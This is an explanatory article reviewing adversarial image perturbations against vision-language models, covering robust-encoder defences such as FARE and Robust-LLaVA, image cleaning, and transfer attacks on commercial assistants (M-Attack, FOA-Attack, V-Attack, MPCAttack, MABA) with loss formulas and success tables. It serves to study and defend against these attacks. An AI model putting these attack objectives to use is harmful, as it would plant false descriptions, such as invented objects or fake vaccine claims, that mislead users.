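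$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

To estimate the maximum, each training step runs an attack in which projected gradient descent searches for the perturbed image $z$ whose embedding lies farthest from the original embedding of $x$. The step then changes the encoder's weights to reduce that distance. If the loss became zero, the new encoder would give every perturbed image the embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one. Embeddings of clean images would also stay the same, so a developer could use the new encoder in an existing vision-language model without retraining the adapter or the language model. Training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

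The training loss uses an untargeted attack, but the training should protect against both targeted and untargeted attacks. Suppose the embedding of a cat picture lies 10 units from the nearest embedding that would make the model write about a car, and no perturbation within the budget can move it more than 3 units. A targeted attacker then cannot make the model write about a car, but an untargeted attacker can still use all 3 units to make the cat harder to recognise. Such a defence should therefore stop targeted attacks before it stops untargeted ones.

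On 500 ImageNet images attacked at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 904 for CLIP but only 82 for FARE. Retraining had already moved FARE's embeddings by 48 on clean images, compared with 293 for TeCoA.

### Results and cost of Robust CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5, another open model, and repeated both kinds of attack. They used six target texts, including a fake email command, an insult, false financial news and the vaccination sentence from 2023. They tried each text on 25 images, making 150 attempts per encoder and budget. For the vaccination sentence, they hand-picked photographs of patients or syringes, so the false caption would suit the picture.

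| Encoder in LLaVA (training budget) | COCO, clean | COCO, untargeted 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, untargeted 4/255 | Targeted success, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (none) | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 0% |

These results match the example of the cat and the car. FARE with the larger training budget stopped every targeted attack, but the untargeted attack still cut the caption score by about 60% and accuracy on VQAv2, a question-answering dataset, by more than half. OpenFlamingo, the model in the 2023 experiment, did worse. With FARE, its COCO score fell from 74.1 to 22.8 under the untargeted attack at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues report targeted results only for LLaVA.

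They write that the new encoder makes stealthy attacks on users "no longer possible". This fairly summarises their targeted tests but is too strong as a general statement. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be around 2%. In the untargeted tests, a hidden perturbation still spoiled many descriptions.

How much FARE reduces performance on clean images depends on the task. With the more robust version of FARE, LLaVA lost 11% of its COCO caption score, and its accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. When the encoder was used as a classifier without a language model, its average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 61.1%, and its accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also became worse at detecting whether a given object was in a picture. A developer can reduce these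 losses by training with a budget of 2/255, but a few targeted attacks then succeed.

### An attacker who knows of the defence

For the results in the table, Schlarmann and colleagues computed the attacks using the defended model's own gradients. They also tested LLaVA on images perturbed to attack OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder. These images transferred well to an undefended LLaVA, whose caption score fell to 25.5. With FARE, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images. A test with only these images would have made FARE look almost perfect, but the direct attack on the defended model reduced its score to 40.9.

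Even an attack designed with knowledge of the defence can be too weak to test it properly. The 2023 attack tried to suppress one human caption per image. The newer one tried each of the five human captions that COCO provides, set aside images whose score had already collapsed, and used its most precise computation on the rest. On 200 images with FARE in OpenFlamingo at 4/255, the older attack reduced the caption score to 55.6, while the newer one reduced it to 21.7 in about an eighth of the time. The older attack may be weaker partly because suppressing one correct caption leaves others available, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

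The number of steps matters for targeted attacks as well. Against the undefended LLaVA at 2/255, attacks with 500 steps succeeded in 59% of attempts, and attacks with 10,000 steps always succeeded. With 500 steps, success ranged from 7 of 25 images for the fake email command to 25 of 25 for the insult. The vaccination sentence worked on only 13 images, although it is one word shorter than the insult, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a target is.

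### Larger robust encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues kept FARE's training short to preserve what CLIP had already learned. Two papers from early 2025 argue that the short training limits the protection, and that developers should use adversarial training on a much larger scale.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) took encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on a web-scale collection of images and then on ImageNet. They trained LLaVA's adapter and language model with these encoders so that the language model could adapt to the different embeddings.

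Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on billions of images and captions. They then used perturbed images again while teaching LLaVA to follow instructions about pictures. The second stage depended on the first, since the same instruction training with an ordinary CLIP encoder produced a model that didn't work at all.

Both teams tested targeted and untargeted attacks, which they computed on the defended models. The table gives COCO caption scores for clean images and untargeted attacks. The targeted column uses the largest budget each team tried (8/255 for Malik and colleagues, 16/255 for Wang and colleagues).

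| Study and encoder or model | Clean | Untargeted 4/255 | Untargeted 8/255 | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues: CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Malik and colleagues: FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 12% |
| Malik and colleagues: Robust-LLaVA, largest encoder | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues: CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues: FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 65% |
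| Wang and colleagues: both stages of adversarial training | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 3.3% |

FARE scored differently in the two studies, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Within each study, the larger adversarial training roughly doubled FARE's caption score under untargeted attack at 4/255. The targeted samples were small. Malik and colleagues used 75 attempts per budget and Wang and colleagues used 60, so their 3.3% success rate was two successes, both with the vaccination sentence.

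Encoder size may explain some of the improvement. The largest encoder in Robust-LLaVA has about one billion parameters, compared with 304 million for the CLIP encoder that FARE modifies. Wang and colleagues also used a larger encoder than CLIP's. Neither comparison separates the effect of size from the effect of training.

On clean images, Robust-LLaVA scored 24.3% on TextVQA, compared with 44.1% for the undefended model, a greater loss than FARE's. Wang and colleagues' model lost much less. It scored 45.1% with only the first stage and 38.9% with both, compared with 46.1% for an undefended LLaVA using the same image size. Achieving this took a lot of computation. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, and their encoder took about a week to train on a large cluster of specialised chips.

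Robust encoders can also be more sensitive to ordinary image corruption. When Malik and colleagues added fog to COCO images, caption scores fell between the mildest and most severe levels by 14% for the undefended model, 84% for FARE and 57% for Robust-LLaVA. A system for outdoor cameras might therefore lose more performance to the weather than the defence preserves under attack.

Adding a robust encoder next to an ordinary one doesn't solve this problem. Malik and colleagues built a model with both, and it almost matched the undefended model's clean score. Under a lighter untargeted attack at 4/255, it scored 18.1, while the model with only the robust encoder scored 93.2. The attacker could mislead the language model through the ordinary encoder.

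*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) returns to the less compute-intensive approach of fine-tuning an existing CLIP encoder, but guides the training with richer text than TeCoA's class names. It aims to classify perturbed images more accurately, a narrower goal than protecting the text that a full vision-language model generates.

### The two aims on one scale

Wang and colleagues point out that a targeted success rate can make an unhelpful model look secure, because a model that refuses to answer or describes something irrelevant never outputs the attacker's sentence. They therefore also compared the models' outputs under targeted attack with the human captions. At 4/255, no targeted attack succeeded against TeCoA or their own model, but TeCoA's captions scored 65 and their model's scored 108.

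Malik and colleagues did the same, which allows both aims to be compared on one scale and fills part of the gap left by the 2023 experiment. Without a defence, the targeted attack at 4/255 reduced the COCO score to 0 and the untargeted attack reduced it to 3.6, so both removed nearly all of the original description. With FARE, the score was 84.1 under the targeted attack and 35.1 under the untargeted one. An attacker who only wanted to remove the original content from the defended model's output would therefore have done much better with the untargeted attack.

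This is evidence against the idea that a model's many correct descriptions protect it from untargeted attacks. The evidence is limited because the targeted score comes from 25 images and the untargeted score from 500. Also, none of the three target texts (a link, a password message and an insult) resembles a caption. A target such as "a dog on a sofa" might be easier to reach and displace more of the original content.

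Wang and colleagues found another sign that a robust encoder changes the attacker's task. When they ran targeted attacks on their own models at 16/255, parts of the target text seemed to be visible in the perturbed images, so the search had partly turned into a typographic attack. They suggest adding images with misleading words to the training, but did not test this.

### Cleaning the image first

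A developer who can't retrain the encoder can try to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls this input sanitisation and classes it as an inference-phase defence, rather than a training-phase defence such as adversarial fine-tuning.

Saving the image as a JPEG discards some fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so small changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. A more elaborate method uses a diffusion model, which can generate images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then has the model reconstruct a clean picture. If the noise is too weak, some of the perturbation survives, and if it is too strong, the reconstruction may lose or invent details.

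Removing only part of a perturbation may not stop an attack. In their 2023 study, Schlarmann and Hein kept the largest 60% of the pixel changes in each untargeted perturbation and set the rest to zero. OpenFlamingo's caption score rose only from 1.7 to 3.7 at 4/255 and from 9.6 to 25.0 at 1/255, still far below the normal 84.0. The targeted attack also remained strong at 4/255, but at 1/255 it depended on keeping more of the perturbation. Compression and blurring don't remove the smallest changes in this way, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that incomplete cleaning would help most against faint targeted attacks.

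Cleaning also damages ordinary images. Malik and colleagues found that going from the mildest to the most severe JPEG compression lowered the undefended model's caption score by 11%, and the same increase in defocus blur lowered it by 27%. FARE's score fell by 8% and 61%. The tests covered accidental damage rather than a defence, but a developer who combined strong blurring with FARE would probably get much worse captions for ordinary images.

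Wang and colleagues mention JPEG compression and random noise as earlier defences, but they compare their own models only with undefended and retrained ones. Their results therefore don't show whether those earlier defences would work better or worse than theirs against targeted or untargeted attacks.

A test of cleaning also needs an attacker who knows about the cleaning step and adapts to it. With either aim, such an attacker can include the step in the objective and search for a perturbation that works on the cleaned image. The rounding in JPEG compression leaves the attacker without useful gradients, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. If the defender adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradients over many random draws. A defence tested only against ordinary perturbations may score well because the attacker did not know about it, as FARE did on the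 transferred images.

An even easier defence is to warn the model in the prompt that the image may contain an adversarial perturbation. Earlier research had reported that changing the prompt made models highly robust, but it used weaker attacks. When Malik and colleagues tried the warning on an undefended LLaVA under a stronger untargeted attack at 4/255, the COCO caption score rose from 3.0 to 5.0.

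## Making commercial models describe a chosen target

Schlarmann and Hein could compute their perturbations through all of OpenFlamingo. Attackers can't do this with commercial models, whose weights are secret, so they compute the perturbation on open surrogate encoders and rely on it transferring to the commercial model. They also change the objective, trying to give the perturbed image nearly the same embedding as a picture of the target and expecting the commercial model to describe that picture.

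### From a target caption to a target image

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, developed this approach on open models that they treated as closed. They used a budget of 8/255 and did not let the attacker change the user's question. For each photograph, they chose a random caption from the COCO dataset as the target and generated a picture of it with Stable Diffusion. In one example, the original image showed an armchair shaped like an avocado and the target was a sketch of a Porsche. BLIP-2 described the perturbed image as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

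Let $f$ be the surrogate's image encoder, $c_{\text{tar}}$ the target caption and $h(c_{\text{tar}})$ the generated picture. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; f(x+\delta)^\top f\big(h(c_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

The product is largest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The attacker needs gradients only from the surrogate, so the image generator can be a closed commercial service.

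A more direct method doesn't need the generated picture. The attacker can use CLIP's text encoder $g$ to match the perturbed image to the caption itself:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; f(x+\delta)^\top g(c_{\text{tar}}).$$

The direct method, which matches image to text, scored far higher on the surrogate than matching image to image. One CLIP encoder gave unaltered photographs an average similarity of 0.14 to the target caption. Matching image to image raised this to 0.30, and the direct method raised it to 0.57. Even pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from the captions scored only 0.31, which suggests that the direct method exploited peculiarities of that encoder.

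The order reversed when Zhao and colleagues gave the images to other models. The table shows the average similarity between each model's answer and the target caption.

| Model | Unaltered image | Image to text | Image to image | Image to image, plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
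| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Image-to-image matching did better than the direct method on all six models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the direct method fitting the surrogate too closely to work on other models. They also cite research suggesting that vision-language models treat a caption much like an unordered collection of words, which would make its embedding an unreliable target.

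Some of the evidence is weak. The gaps for Img2Prompt and LLaVA are tiny. BLIP and BLIP-2 have identical image-to-text results under all five text encoders used for scoring, so one set may be a copying error. The results for UniDiffuser and MiniGPT-4 still support the conclusion.

These figures are similarity scores, not success rates, and even unaltered images score around 0.4 against unrelated captions. Transfer alone therefore had almost no effect on LLaVA. The attack became much stronger when the attacker could also query the victim model. The attacker adds small random changes to the image, observes which ones bring the answer closer to the target, and uses the results to estimate a gradient. Each estimate took 100 queries, which the company running a commercial model might notice.

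### Why matching crops transfers better

Later papers call this method AttackVLM. In March 2025, Li and colleagues reported that it succeeded on only 2% of images against GPT-4o. An attack by Dong and colleagues on Google's Bard had reached 22% in 2023. Li and colleagues found that failed perturbations from three earlier methods resembled evenly distributed noise, with no clear details from the target.

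Their own method, M-Attack, cuts a random crop from the perturbed image before each update and enlarges it to full size. The attacker then adjusts the pixels so that the crop's embedding moves towards the target's:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,\,\text{crop}}\Big[\cos\big(f_k(\text{crop}(x+\delta)),\,f_k(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target image and $f_k$ is one of three CLIP encoders. The attacker can also crop the target image, but this makes little difference.

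When an attacker matches whole images, the perturbation can rely on a pattern that works only at one position and scale. Random cropping moves and resizes the pattern at every step, so the attacker has to find changes that resemble the target in many partial views. Details of the target build up in the middle of the image, where the crops overlap most.

The experiments support this explanation. Whole-image matching brought the perturbed images closest to the target on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. This is the same overfitting that Zhao and colleagues suspected. Rotating or shifting the image, which also cuts off part of it, worked fairly well in place of cropping, but changing the colours did not. Crops must also be large enough to contain something meaningful. When each crop covered only 10% to 40% of the image, success fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o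 and to zero on Claude 3.5.

Li and colleagues also sketch a proof that matching parts of images can be easier than matching whole ones. The proof explains less than the experiments do, because the experiments had already shown that a close match on the surrogate doesn't guarantee transfer.

The choice of surrogates also matters and affects each commercial model differently. Removing the one surrogate encoder of the three that divides the image into coarse patches lowered success on GPT-4o only from 95% to 91%, but lowered it on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. Removing the encoder with the finest patches lowered success on GPT-4o to 66% and on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 39%. Li and colleagues infer that Claude depends more on overall structure and the other two more on detail. This is a guess, since outsiders can't inspect these models' encoders.

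### M-Attack's strongest and weakest results

The main test used 100 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the success rate measured by caption similarity, then by the two stricter keyword measures.

| Commercial model | Similarity above 0.3 | More than half the keywords | Every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
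| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 59% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 20% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |

Three of these models, o1 and the two "thinking" versions, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they were about as easy to mislead as the others. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models reason only in text, after the vision encoder has misread the image.

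The success rate depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, it was 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, it was 26%, 11% and 1%, respectively.

A larger test with 1,000 images also gave lower figures. By the same rule, M-Attack succeeded on 86.8% of images on GPT-4o, 76.3% on Gemini 2.0 and 19.4% on Claude 3.5. An older method, AnyAttack, did slightly better on Claude 3.5, at 21.1%.

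### Matching parts of the picture

M-Attack matches only the embedding of the whole picture, not those of the separate patches. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, match the patches as well. Their method, FOA-Attack, sorts the patch embeddings of each image into a few clusters and then pairs the clusters of the perturbed image with those of the target. Its loss on one surrogate is

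$$L = 1-\cos(X,Y) + \eta\sum_{a,b}\pi_{ab}\,C_{ab}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the whole-picture embeddings, and $C_{ab}$ is the distance between cluster $a$ of the perturbed image and cluster $b$ of the target. The weight $\pi_{ab}$ is how much of cluster $a$ is paired with cluster $b$, and an algorithm chooses these weights to keep the total distance small. A dog on the left of the target image can therefore guide changes on the right of the original. The number $\eta$ sets the importance of this cluster matching. FOA-Attack also gives more weight to surrogates on which the loss is falling slowly, so that an easily fooled encoder doesn't dominate the search.

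Jia and colleagues tested FOA-Attack on 1,000 images, using the same three surrogates as M-Attack and a stricter similarity cut-off of 0.5. FOA-Attack succeeded on 75.1% of images against GPT-4o, compared with 60.3% for M-Attack. Its success rate was 77.3% against GPT-4.1, 53.4% against Gemini 2.0, 15.8% against Claude 3.7 and 11.9% against Claude 3.5. In a smaller test with 100 images, it succeeded on 81% against OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

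Part of FOA-Attack's improvement comes from repeating failed attacks with more clusters. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-4o on 76% of 100 images, three points more than M-Attack and well within the margin of error. A second attempt raised the rate to 81% and two more raised it to 84%, while the computing time grew from 113 to 410 minutes. M-Attack took 90 minutes and had no second attempt, so the comparison somewhat favours FOA-Attack.

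The two papers report similar results for M-Attack. On GPT-4o with 1,000 images, both give a success rate of 86.8% at a cut-off of 0.3, and their figures at 0.5 differ by about one point. Their results for AttackVLM, the method from 2023, are far apart. With the same surrogate, budget and cut-off of 0.3, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 2% on GPT-4o and Jia and colleagues report 69.9%, possibly because the two teams implemented the attack differently. M-Attack's success on GPT-4o therefore looks well established, but it is less certain how much of that success comes from cropping.

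### Changing one object in a scene

These methods try to replace the model's entire description of an image. *V-Attack* tries to change one object in the description, such as a banana into an apple, and leave the rest unchanged.

This is difficult because a patch's embedding contains information from the whole image. Each attention layer of the encoder computes a list of numbers, called a value vector, for every patch and then mixes these vectors across patches. V-Attack works on the value vectors of the last attention layer before that layer mixes them. These vectors describe their own part of the image more clearly than the finished patch embeddings do. In one example, the highest similarity to the word "dog" was 0.28 among the value vectors and 0.22 among the finished embeddings.

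The attacker names the original object and its replacement in words. The method selects the set $I$ of patches whose value vectors best match the original word, and then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i\in I}\big[s_i(\text{target}) - s_i(\text{source})\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and a word. The formula combines a pull towards the new object with a push away from the old one. It also returns to matching images with text, which had transferred badly in 2023. V-Attack adds random crops and several surrogates, so the earlier failure may have been due to how the attacker did the matching rather than to the use of text.

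The main test used 300 COCO photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255. GPT-4o chose the objects and scored the answers, giving half a point for partial changes. Against GPT-4o itself, V-Attack averaged 0.668 for captions and 0.597 for questions about the object, while M-Attack averaged 0.544 and 0.475. The researchers also tested several models from 2025, the most recent commercial systems targeted in this line of attacks.

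| Commercial model | Average score, captions | Average score, questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.589 | 0.378 |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 |

The scoring allows half points, so these averages don't show the share of images on which the attack fully succeeded. GPT-5's caption score of 0.534, for example, could come from full success on anywhere from 7% to 53% of images.

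### One objective for both aims

MPCAttack pulls the whole image towards a target and pushes it away from its original content. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that earlier attacks transferred poorly because all their surrogates had learned in the same way, by matching images with captions. They therefore combine a CLIP-type encoder with InternVL3, which learned to answer questions about images, and DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. The attacker joins the three models' embeddings into one long list of numbers. The embeddings of the original and target images also include information from written descriptions of those images.

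Let $s_t$ be the perturbed image's similarity to the target and $s_o$ its similarity to the original. Without a factor that adjusts the balance between the two aims, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{e^{s_t/\tau}+e^{s_o/\tau}}=\log\Big(1+e^{(s_o-s_t)/\tau}\Big).$$

The number $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The second form shows that only the gap between $s_o$ and $s_t$ matters, so raising the similarity to the target by 0.1 helps as much as lowering the similarity to the original by 0.1.

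Li, Xu and colleagues compare the commercial model's answer with its descriptions of the target and the original image to calculate a success rate for each aim.

| Commercial model | Targeted, M-Attack | Targeted, MPCAttack | Untargeted, M-Attack | Untargeted, MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 78.4% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 49.2% | 78.9% | 81.3% | 97.6% |
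| Claude 3.5 | 3.5% | 8.2% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

The untargeted rate is higher in every case, as it was for the open models. On Claude 3.5, MPCAttack's two rates differ by 58.5 points, so for at least 58.5% of images, Claude's answer matched neither its original description nor the target. Claude's low targeted rates therefore don't mean that it kept describing the images correctly.

Some of Claude's untargeted rate may have little to do with the attack. Chain of Attack, an older method, almost never reached its target on any of the four models. Its untargeted rate was between 5% and 8% on three of them, but 36.1% on Claude 3.5. Claude's descriptions may be more sensitive to faint changes in an image, or they may vary more from one request to the next. Asking Claude to describe each unaltered image twice would help to separate these explanations.

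Under both M-Attack and MPCAttack, GPT-5 was easier to steer towards describing a whole new image than the older GPT-4o. For single objects, V-Attack worked better on GPT-4o, with a caption score of 0.668 compared with 0.534 on GPT-5. These results do not clearly show that the newer model was more robust.

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents SAGA, which uses the attention of one open model to find the regions that most influence its interpretation of the image. The attacker then uses the perturbation budget on these regions in a planned order. SAGA changed the images less than the strongest earlier attacks and had higher success rates on every commercial model tested. The largest gain was on Gemini models, where the success rate was 44% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier method. That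 would be a gain of 22 percentage points if the earlier rate was 50%, but only 4.4 points if it was 10%. Combining attention from several open models did not improve the results further.

### How precisely the model describes the target

An attacker who wants a particular false description needs the model's answer to match more than the theme of that description. Jia and colleagues repeated their count at several similarity cut-offs, so readers can check how much control the attacks give. The second column paraphrases the instructions given to the language model that scored the answers.

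| Cut-off | What a score just above it means | M-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme | 86.8% | 94.8% | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, details missing | 60.3% | 75.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 38.8% | 57.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | Same subject, closely related description | 23.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | Close to identical meaning | 4.7% | 11.2% | 0.4% |

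On GPT-4o, the attacker could usually choose the subject of the description but rarely all of its content. FOA-Attack similarly matched at least one keyword for 92% of images on GPT-4o, but every keyword for only 27%. On Claude 3.5, it matched every keyword for 5% of images.

The strictest cut-off may understate the attacker's control, because two honest descriptions of the same picture can differ in their details. Having the model describe each target image twice would show how high a score is realistic. But the scoring is lenient about extra information. The judge is told to give a high score even if only one description includes it, as long as the two don't contradict each other. An answer that mentions both the target and the original object can therefore count as a success.

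The attacker also has less choice of target than in the white-box experiments. Schlarmann and Hein could make a model output an exact sentence, but the image-to-image methods require a picture of the target and give the attacker no direct control over the wording.

The paper that introduced MABA, an untargeted attack, argues that targeted attacks often shift the meaning only slightly. Li, Xu and colleagues reported the average similarity between models' answers before and after each attack. For AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, it was between 0.71 and 0.81 on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0, so the criticism fits these older methods. On the same models, it was between 0.14 and 0.22 for M-Attack and between 0.05 and 0.06 for MPCAttack, so these newer attacks removed most of the original meaning even when they didn't reproduce the target exactly. On Claude 3.5, the similarity was still 0.43 after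 M-Attack and 0.33 after MPCAttack.

V-Attack is designed to make a small change to what a model describes. In one of its examples, GPT-4o described an apple next to a black telephone on an office desk. The telephone and the desk were in the image, but the attacker had made up the apple. A user who checked the two real details would have had more reason to believe the apple was there too.

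## Making models lose the original content

An attacker who only wants to hide what a picture shows can push the picture's embedding away from its original position, without using a target image. The model then describes whatever results. Researchers tried this on a commercial chatbot in 2023, well before M-Attack.

### Google's Bard in 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, perturbed 100 photographs within a budget of 16/255 and asked Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, to describe them. They computed the perturbations on three open vision encoders $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$:

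$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big\|f_i(x+\delta)-f_i(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

The sum is large when the encoders place the perturbed picture far from the original. Using several encoders helped in a smaller test with 20 images, where perturbations computed on one encoder misled Bard on at most one image, those computed on two misled it on two or three, and those computed on all three misled it on four.

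A second attack raised the probability that three open vision-language models would write a sentence the attacker had chosen. Dong and colleagues used a target sentence because suppressing one correct description would leave other correct descriptions available.

An attack counted as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong. Errors in colour, number or background didn't count, and neither did invented details. The answer didn't have to match the target sentence, so both attacks were judged as untargeted. The first attack succeeded on 22% of images and the second on 10%. Bard made no such errors on the unaltered images.

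The attacks also used different surrogates, so this gap doesn't show that pushing away works better than pulling towards a target. Dong and colleagues suggest that commercial vision encoders resemble open ones, while commercial language models are much larger than the open models used in the second attack. If so, the first attack's advantage came from attacking only the encoder.

They then gave the images from the first attack to three other assistants.

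| Assistant | Wrong main object | Refused to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% |

Bing Chat refused many images because it detected noise in them. If refusals counted as successful attacks, the attack success rate against it would be 56%, higher than against GPT-4V. Bard has the lowest rate whether or not refusals count. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

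### Why one wrong word is not enough

The many possible descriptions were less of a problem when attackers targeted services that return labels, because the attacker had only a short list to eliminate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) defined an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision as one that removes the three highest-ranked labels from the result. In its example, labels for weapons replaced labels for camera equipment.

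Because free text has no such list, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* that an untargeted attack has to destroy the meaning that the correct answers share. They designed the Modality Alignment Breaking Attack (MABA) to do this. They count an attack as successful if the model's answer is no longer consistent in meaning with a correct caption.

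Schlarmann and Hein's results support only part of this argument. Their attack on OpenFlamingo removed most of the correct content by suppressing a single human caption. Against a robust encoder, however, the same attack was much weaker than one that tried five captions, so the number of correct answers seems to matter more when the model is harder to attack.

### Suppressing distinctive features

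MABA perturbs the image using one open CLIP model with an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$. MABA's simplest objective lowers the similarity between the embeddings of the image and a correct caption. Captions with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, so moving the image's embedding away from one caption should also move it away from many paraphrases. MABA adds two parts to help the perturbation transfer to other models.

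The first part changes how the encoder represents the patches of an image. At a given layer, let $z$ be a table with one row of numbers for each of the $n$ patches. Subtracting the average row leaves the differences between patches:

$$H=z-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}z.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. The average captures what the patches have in common, such as the general layout, while $H$ contains local details such as texture. Li, Yang and colleagues treat these details as the features that distinguish one image from another.

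Suppose an encoder had only four patches and one number per patch, with 9 for a patch containing a cat and 1 for each of three background patches. The average is 3, and the patches differ from it by 6, −2, −2 and −2. If the attack shrinks these differences to 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the average is still 3 but the cat stands out much less.

Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per patch, so MABA applies singular value decomposition, which splits $H$ into separate patterns and gives each a strength, its singular value $\sigma_i$. The attack reduces the $k$ largest values at several middle layers $\mathcal{L}$:

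$$L_{\text{supp}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\sigma_i^{(l)}\big)^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how much extra weight the strongest patterns receive.

Li, Yang and colleagues chose this objective after examining earlier attacks. On four encoders, every attack they tested weakened the ten strongest patterns and made the next forty relatively stronger, and more effective attacks did this more. This correlation doesn't prove that weakening the patterns causes the wrong answers. A test on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, gives some support for a causal link, since suppressing a small share of the patterns worked best. Putting too much weight on suppression made the attack less effective, because the perturbation then moved the image less far from its meaning.

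### A stand-in for the adapter

The second part imitates the victim's adapter, which differs from model to model and which the attacker can't inspect. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a substitute using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(a,b)=\iint p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\,da\,db.$$

If a collection has equal numbers of identical cat pictures and identical car pictures, and each kind always has its own caption, the picture determines the caption and the mutual information between them is one bit. Shuffling the captions at random makes the picture useless for predicting the caption, so the mutual information falls to zero.

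The substitute is a matrix $A$ that reduces image and caption embeddings to about seven-eighths of their original number of dimensions. Training chooses $A$ so that the reduced embedding of an image reveals as much as possible about that of its caption. Mutual information is hard to calculate for such long lists of numbers, so a small neural network estimates it by learning to give matching pairs higher scores than mismatched ones. With a correct caption $y$ and a weight $\lambda$ on the suppression part, the attacker solves

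$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(A^{\top}f(x+\delta),\,A^{\top}g(y)\big)+\lambda L_{\text{supp}}.$$

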